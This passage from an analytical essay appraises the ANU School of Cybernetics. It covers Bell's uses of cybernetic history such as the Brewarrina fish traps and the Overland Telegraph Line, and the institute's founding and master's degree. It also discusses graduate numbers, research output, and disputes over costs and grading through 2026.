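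The School has relied heavily on this example, sometimes with less care than Bell. She notes that estimates of the traps' age range from 4,000 to 40,000 years. The School's *The new cybernetics* gives 35,000 years for such traps without mentioning the dispute, and says people used those at Brewarrina continuously until the 1930s. Bell says the local community still fishes there when it can. In the School's *What is cybernetics?* (2023), Daniell calls Indigenous peoples "our first cyberneticists".

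The fish traps fit the idea of feedback, since their keepers presumably watched the river and the fish and adjusted the stones. Calling them cybernetic adds little, however, and puts very old knowledge under an American term from the 1940s. The lesson about maintenance is stronger, because a company can release an AI system and stop supporting it a few years later. Bell is right that engineers could learn from people who planned for their grandchildren. It is less clear how far the lesson applies to AI, since the people who maintained the traps also ate the fish and lived beside the river, while the owners of a large AI system may never meet the people it affects.

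### The telegraph line

Bell tried the approach on a modern technology, the Overland Telegraph Line, in her *2023 Ann Moyal Lecture* at the National Library of Australia (Bell, 2023). The line joined Adelaide to Darwin in 1872 and, through undersea cables, Australia to London. It ran for nearly 3,000 kilometres on some 36,000 poles. Eleven repeater stations boosted the signal, each with at least 300 glass battery cells that needed pure water and regular supplies of chemicals.

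Most histories of the Line end when the builders joined the wires, but Bell asked who kept it running afterwards. She focused on one repeater station, Strangways Springs, on the land of the Arabana people. Operators there worked twelve-hour shifts, listening to each message and keying it again down the wire. Linesmen replaced poles and tended batteries. Two brothers from Afghanistan, Faiz and Tag Mahomet, brought supplies once a year with 53 camels, and a Chinese baker fed the railway workers who came later. The Arabana worked on the surrounding sheep station for rations, or for half of what white workers earned, while fences, wells and livestock changed their country.

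In a speech a year before the lecture, reported in ANU School of Cybernetics' *Lessons from our pre-history* (2022), Bell said that news from London took five minutes on a bad day. The lecture gives about eight hours for a telegram. Electricity crosses a continent almost at once, so the longer time presumably reflects the people who had to receive and resend each message, and anyone who studied only the wire would badly misjudge the Line's speed.

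The lecture also shows how long the effects of a technical choice can last. The surveyors ran the Line close to water because the stations needed it. According to *What can telegraphy teach us about technology?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2025), railways, roads and eventually the National Broadband Network followed much the same corridor. Near the town of Marree, the water that attracted the surveyors now regularly washes out the road.

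Whether any of this makes the Line a *cybernetic* system depends on the definition. An operator who repeats a message is a relay, not a feedback loop, but Bell uses the word to mean that the Line's technical, cultural and ecological parts can't be understood separately. She acknowledged that historians had already studied it as a "socio-technical system", and her account would lose little if she used their term.

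Bell's material contains a feedback loop, though she didn't analyse it as one. The sheep station had about 9,000 sheep in 1865 and nearly 50,000 five years later. When the springs couldn't support them, the owners dug wells and dammed creeks, which let them keep still more animals. Each correction increased the pressure that had made it necessary. A cybernetician like Wiener would ask what finally stopped the growth, which would take the analysis beyond a list of connected parts.

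### Where the history is selective

Bell presents early cybernetics as a response to the war by people who wanted a less destructive future, but it also grew out of wartime weapons research. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had worked on a device to predict where an enemy bomber would fly, so that gunners could aim ahead of it. The device never went into service, but working on the problem encouraged Wiener to treat the pilot and his aircraft as one feedback system. Engineers had already been building feedback controls for guns and ships, and Bell cites a history of this earlier work in her 2021 lecture.

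After the war, Wiener publicly refused to help with missile research. John von Neumann, another leading member of the Macy group, later worked on the hydrogen bomb. So when Bell says that cybernetics "had a politic", meaning a point of view about how people should build systems, she is describing only some of its members. The same mathematics can guide a helmsman or a missile, so a school that wants safe and responsible technology has to get those values from elsewhere.

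The break between cybernetics and AI was also less sharp than the essays of 2020 and 2021 suggest. Pangaro (2020) begins his timeline of cybernetics in 1943, when McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described simplified brain cells as a network that could compute. Minsky built an early neural network before Dartmouth, and Shannon took part in discussions of both cybernetics and AI. Language models now do much of what the Dartmouth proposal listed, and they run on neural networks that adjust themselves in response to their errors. This makes it hard to support Bell's claim, in her essay for engineers, that AI lost the idea of feedback.

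Bell gives a more balanced version elsewhere. In Broudo's 2022 interview, *The New Cybernetics*, she says that the cybernetics conversations "spawned artificial intelligence" through the same people. In the 2021 lecture she calls AI arguably a direct product of cybernetics that tried to erase its parent. There is some support for the claim about erasure, since McCarthy later wrote that he had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape the association with cybernetics. But he did so because he thought its focus on analogue feedback was mistaken and didn't want to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him, not because he rejected anthropology or ecology.

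Bell thinks AI lacks a social and ecological side, which is a fair criticism of the Dartmouth proposal. Only a minority in cybernetics had been interested in these subjects too, among them the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who belonged to the Macy group and wrote about circular causes in nature. Bell herself says that ecology received more attention in a later wave, in California in the 1960s and 1970s, so her version of cybernetics combines the best of several decades.

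It also combines several schools of thought. In The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*, the historian Andrew Pickering describes a branch that saw the brain mainly as an organ for acting and adapting to unfamiliar situations. This supports Bell's view that there was an alternative to the picture of the mind as a reasoner used in AI. Daniell adds a French group more interested in how living things maintain themselves. She also places Skinner, whom Bell had connected with Dartmouth, at the Macy Conferences, although he was not a core member.

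By the 1970s the word "cybernetics" had largely vanished from public discussion, as Yuk Hui notes in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, citing the literary scholar Katherine Hayles. This seems to have happened partly because engineers took over control theory, computer scientists took over neural networks, and American military research money went to AI. The field's claim to apply to almost everything seems to have contributed too, since people could easily borrow its ideas but had trouble making it their own discipline. This last problem should worry the ANU most, because a new discipline that covers technology, people and the environment is just as broad.

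### The case for a new cybernetics

The School says people need to "reappraise and refit" cybernetics for this century rather than revive the old field unchanged. Part of its case is about the term "AI". The School points out that search engines and drones could count as AI, though people don't usually call them that, and that by some definitions nobody has invented AI yet. It prefers to study cyber-physical systems, together with the people and places around them. In Gibb's *The Cyberneticist* (2023), Bell compares the usual approach to AI with reading out lists of ingredients and never discussing the finished dish. She says cybernetics keeps humans in the conversation from the beginning.

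This is a reasonable account of what the School pays attention to, but the School sometimes promises more. ANU School of Cybernetics' *What is cybernetics?* says that the practice "prevents the unintended consequences" of new technologies. That conflicts with Bell's argument in the Boyer Lectures that people rarely foresee what a technology will do. In the telegraph lecture she makes a claim that is easier to defend, that after 150 years of connected systems nobody should believe a company that says it expects no unintended consequences.

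Bell responds to the charge that cybernetics failed by suggesting, in the 2021 lecture, that it lasted because it was a loose framework rather than a prescription. Later generations could adapt it, and she sees its influence everywhere now. This is plausible as a history of ideas, but it is hard to see what would count against it, since both survival and absorption into other fields would look like success.

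Cybernetics is a weaker precedent for a new profession. A profession needs some agreement about what its members know and are responsible for, and employers who will hire them under that name. Cybernetics influenced many engineers, artists and computer scientists but left few people who called themselves cyberneticians. If the ANU's version succeeds in the same way, its graduates will take better habits into jobs that already exist. That could be worthwhile, but it would not require the new branch of engineering that Bell and Daniell set out to build in 2020.

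## What did the ANU build on these ideas, and what came of it?

The 3A Institute was already open when Australians heard the Boyer Lectures. Brian Schmidt, then the ANU's vice-chancellor, had recruited Bell as the first of five Entrepreneurial Fellows. Bell already had her main idea when The Canberra Times reported the launch. She told the paper that computer science and engineering were "two ways in" to a world of data and semi-autonomous machines, but she thought there was room for another.

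The university founded the institute with Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, the national science agency, as part of a ten-year expansion of engineering and computer science. Its backers had somewhat different aims. In OpenGov Asia's *ANU announces 10-year plan to develop Artificial Intelligence capabilities*, Schmidt hopes for research and policy that draw on anthropology, economics and philosophy as well as engineering. Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, wants to seed new industries, while Bell talks about risk, privacy and trust. In its research repository, ANU set more concrete goals, including a distinctive set of questions and a first wave of certified practitioners.

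So the lectures can't have set the institute's programme, and some of the programme may not have originated with Bell. The journalist Julie Hare quotes a 2022 interview with her in The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*. In the interview, Bell recalled that Schmidt had phoned her in Silicon Valley because he wanted to train engineers who also thought about the human side of their work.

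The lectures could still have influenced the teaching, which Bell's team designed over the following year. One of its principles was that origin stories matter, which was also the theme of her third lecture. But the staff who described the course in 2020 didn't mention the lectures, and Bell had already used the history of engineering to explain the institute in September 2017. In the lectures, she was most likely making the public case for a project whose outline she had already settled.

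### Teaching the discipline into existence

The institute planned to spend three years on case studies before starting a master's degree, but early in 2018 Bell told her small team to start teaching much sooner. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), she expected the world to have changed by 2021 and thought organisations needed trained people immediately. The team would work out the discipline by teaching it, revising the curriculum as it went.

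Bell was right that the world would change, and by starting early the institute had students and sponsors within about eighteen months. But her argument lacked evidence on whether AI systems really fail in the gaps between specialists, which the postponed case studies might have supplied. Students can tell their teachers which classes worked, but not whether a mine or a hospital needs a new kind of engineer.

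The team chose its first students in several stages, looking beyond academic and professional records for people who would take risks, cope with uncertainty and work with others very unlike themselves. Sixteen people accepted places with scholarships, which Microsoft, KPMG and the bank Macquarie helped to fund. The companies also suggested ideas for students to explore and introduced them to people in industry. The funding probably attracted people who would not have risked a year's fees on a field without a settled name. It also meant that the first intake could not show whether students would pay for the degree, and that a company selling AI was helping to train people who might one day regulate it.

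From February to November 2019 the students attended seminars and workshops and worked in a lab. They analysed cyber-physical systems through industry cases, learned programming and the basics of hardware and networks, and built their own systems. Early in 2020 each did a final project with an industry or research partner. The students recorded their reactions in video diaries and surveys, and staff changed the courses during the year in response. The institute also turned some of the material into short courses and tried them out in large Australian companies.

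Most of the teaching principles follow Bell's arguments closely. Students studied a technology's history to understand why people design it as they do today, and practised framing questions before trying to solve problems. The teachers chose material by a wide range of people, which fits Bell's complaint that makers overlook anyone unlike themselves. Students also learned to analyse the whole system around a piece of code and identify where someone might intervene in it. The emphasis on learning by doing owes less to her arguments, and was partly a way to find out how to improve the course.

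In Daniell's account, students were central to transdisciplinary practice, the full merging of disciplines, which she compared to baking a cake. The teachers would supply more than a dozen fields, from law and ecology to physics and design, and the students would connect them by building things. Some of the original disciplines might eventually become unrecognisable. Daniell also thought that a new field takes on the values of its first members, so "it matters who is in the room". One of her examples was the Club of Rome, a group that studied the limits to economic growth and whose thinking helped produce ecological economics.

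This is a lot to expect of a one-year course. A student who has learned some programming and some anthropology can combine them in a project without creating a method that anyone else could use. Unless somebody writes down how the two connect, that knowledge is lost when the student leaves. Daniell's own worry was that the result might be only another iteration of systems science. Ruling that out would require finding something that graduates can do and a good systems scientist can't.

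Half of the first cohort wanted to go on to PhDs, which surprised and delighted the staff. This was good for a new research field but less helpful for the urgent need that had brought the degree forward, because a doctorate keeps future practitioners at university for several more years.

### From institute to School

The 3A Institute was what the ANU School of Cybernetics calls an innovation institute, a place to try new kinds of education alongside the university's established programmes. In January 2021 it became a regular school, with the master's as its main degree. The School lists Microsoft, KPMG, Meta and the National Library of Australia among the organisations that have since given it more than $10,000. The Department of Defence and the Commonwealth Bank supported the master's in particular. This suggests that some large employers valued the training, though Bell sat on the bank's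 board until 2023.

The degree has kept much of its 2019 design. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics Application pack for study in 2027*, half of the 48 units go to a course on building cyber-physical systems in a lab, a quarter to framing questions about such systems, and the rest to "Cybernetic Practice", which uses case studies to follow systems from planning to maintenance. Students also complete 140 hours of professional experience. They don't need to know how to code, but they learn some basic Python.

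The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2026 Masters Demo Day showcase* (2026) describes what that year's students built. One made a device that measures soil saturation as an early sign of flooding. Another designed a home system to help people plan and organise their lives. It learns how much its user can manage at different times. She based it partly on the homeostat, a machine the cyberneticist Ross Ashby built in 1948 that could regain its balance after a disturbance. A third student's machine listens to a person's beat and raps along in time.

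Students make these prototypes halfway through the course, so it would be unfair to judge them as finished products. They show that students learn to build small systems that sense and respond. But practitioners of Bell's profession would have to keep a fleet of mine trucks safe for years, and building a prototype gives little practice at that.

### Graduates and research

By mid-2026, 121 people had enrolled in the master's and 89 had graduated, according to internal data that a whistleblower gave to The Hare Report. Hare calls this a 30 per cent dropout rate, but the other 32 people are 26 per cent of the total, and some were probably still studying. The data also show 15 students enrolled that semester and eight more who were active but not enrolled. If the 121 includes those 23, nine people, or about 7 per cent, left without the degree. Some of the nine may have a graduate certificate,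 which ANU awards to students who leave after finishing the first semester.

The more important figure may be the 89 graduates, or about 13 a year. The School takes no more than 20 students at a time. A small class makes sense for an experiment, but the institute wanted to prepare people to manage AI at scale. The ANU's School of Computing had about 1,700 students in 2023, so a single course on Bell's questions in its degrees would have reached far more future engineers.

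The ANU School of Cybernetics says its graduates have gone on to PhDs and to senior roles in digital services, data and AI in government, non-profits and industry, but it doesn't say how many went where. The School selects applicants partly for "intellectual leadership", shown by awards, publications or products, so many might have reached senior posts without the degree. A fairer test of the degree's effect would compare graduates with applicants who were interviewed but not admitted.

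Some graduates return to their previous employers, and others change careers. In its answers to applicants, the School says that cybernetic practitioners work across many fields. When asked whether the degree is in science or engineering, the School says only that it is "a degree in the field of cybernetics". So far, the degree seems to be spreading through existing occupations, as the older cybernetics did.

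The first two doctoral students graduated in January 2026 (ANU School of Cybernetics, *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates*, 2026). Lorenn Ruster studied how entrepreneurial organisations can practise responsible AI. Ned Cooper, who has a background in law and technology, studied how people take part in machine learning research and development, and spent some time at Google. He then joined a Cornell University lab to work on human-AI interaction design and AI governance. Both topics are useful and close to Bell's concerns, but researchers in responsible AI and human-computer interaction already work on them. Cooper's move shows that an established field values the training, but it is only weak evidence of a new discipline.

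The rest of the School's research is harder to judge. Woroni, the ANU student newspaper, wrote in 2025 that the School produced little, but gave no count of publications. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) lists work on the telegraph and a white paper on early warning systems, written with authors from the World Economic Forum and the World Meteorological Organization. Angie Abdilla, a professor at the School, was one of more than 100 contributors to the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI. The School's highlights also include a good deal of media commentary, art and public events, but no standard or method of assessing AI systems that outside engineers have adopted.

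The ANU School of Cybernetics was built around cyber-physical systems, so generative AI, which produces text and images, was awkward for it. Bell had expected AI to move off screens and into machines, but after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 most people encountered it on a screen. The School adapted fairly quickly. In 2023 Bell led a report on generative AI for Australia's science minister, and the School took part in a parliamentary inquiry into the technology's use in education. In 2025 the School began a workshop called My First LLM, which shows teachers, school students and public servants how large language models work. In 2026 it ran versions that needed no computer, including one for political scientists.

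These workshops and the School's short courses, which had hundreds of participants in 2025, probably reach more people than the master's does. The workshops also fit the 3A Institute's habit of asking how a system works before deciding what to do with it. But they are general education about AI, and attending one does not make someone a practitioner.

The School still describes its master's as the only one in applied cybernetics in the world, which means that no other university has copied it in seven years. A 2025 review reaccredited the degree for another five years, and the School quotes a comment from it that more universities "ought to be teaching this". Recognition from abroad has come partly through systems research. In September 2026 the School reported Daniell's election to a global role in that field, and the International Federation for Systems Research (IFSR) publishes a biography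 of her that mentions her part in starting the master's. This is closer to a development within systems science than to a new branch of engineering.

### The founder as vice-chancellor

Bell directed the School until the end of 2023 and became vice-chancellor of the ANU in January 2024. Daniell was appointed to succeed her as director for a two-year term starting that March, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024). In October, Bell announced a plan to cut the university's annual costs by $250 million. The proposal in ANU's *VC's staff update* (2024) would keep all 42 schools, centres and institutes in the academic colleges. The College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics would take in mathematics and environmental studies and become the College of Systems and Society. The new name leaves out cybernetics, but it is arguably a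 better summary of what Bell had been teaching.

The cuts drew attention to how much the School cost. Woroni complained that the School had 28 academic staff and just 15 PhD students, while tutorials elsewhere often held 30 or more people. The paper also objected that the School had given professorships to people with no doctorate and little research. The ANU replied that the appointments had followed all relevant procedures.

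The ANU later asked Woroni to retract the article. In January 2026 the editors instead amended it and apologised for not putting their claims about scholarships, staff-to-student ratios and appointments in proper context. At the request of college staff, they added that Cybernetics, like many other parts of the university, had seen substantial budget cuts. Comparing staff numbers with PhD students alone was incomplete, because the School also teaches up to 20 master's students and runs short courses. Even so, 28 academics is a lot for about 35 degree students.

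The financial figures in The Hare Report, which come from confidential university documents, are harder to dismiss. In 2023 the School had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students and total revenue of $258,000 from fees, philanthropy and research. It cost about $7 million to run, so the university had to cover roughly $228,000 per student. The university covered about $22,000 per student at the School of Music, where Bell's administration proposed cuts that it later dropped.

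A per-student figure makes a research school look expensive because it includes the cost of research and public work as well as teaching. But the revenue also includes research income, so the School was not earning much from research that year either. A former senior academic told Hare that a university can reasonably use profits from computing to support a strategically important field. That is true, so the case for the School depends on how important its field is.

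The ANU and Hare also seem to disagree about how far the School shared in the cuts. The university told a senator that Cybernetics had made the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college, which included reducing headcount by about 30 per cent. In Hare's data, academic positions rose from 18 to 22 between 2023 and September 2025, while positions supporting teaching and research fell from 20 to eight. Both accounts could be true. Hare's total fell by 21 per cent, but it measures full-time equivalents, while the university gave a headcount over a different period.

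Woroni also cites a report in the Australian Financial Review, a national newspaper, on a whistleblower's analysis of the School's marks. According to the analysis, 91 per cent of grades from 2019 to 2024 were high distinctions and nobody failed. The ANU told Woroni that small cohorts often have higher grades. Careful selection of students may also explain some of the high grades, but grades this uniform are little help in judging how well the course works. No official finding on the marking has appeared.

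Bell resigned as vice-chancellor in September 2025. Bishop (2025), in *Message from the Chancellor*, told staff that Bell would take leave and then return to the School.

### The School in late 2026

Daniell remains director, and a 2026 ANU job advertisement lists Matthew Holt as deputy director. The School is recruiting again after the cuts. It advertised tenure-track posts from lecturer to associate professor until 15 September, and is selecting master's students for 2027. The one-year degree will cost Australian students $39,925 and international students $57,640, before any scholarship. The advertisement for the new posts, *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer / Associate Professor*, still lists establishing cybernetics in Australia among the School's aims.
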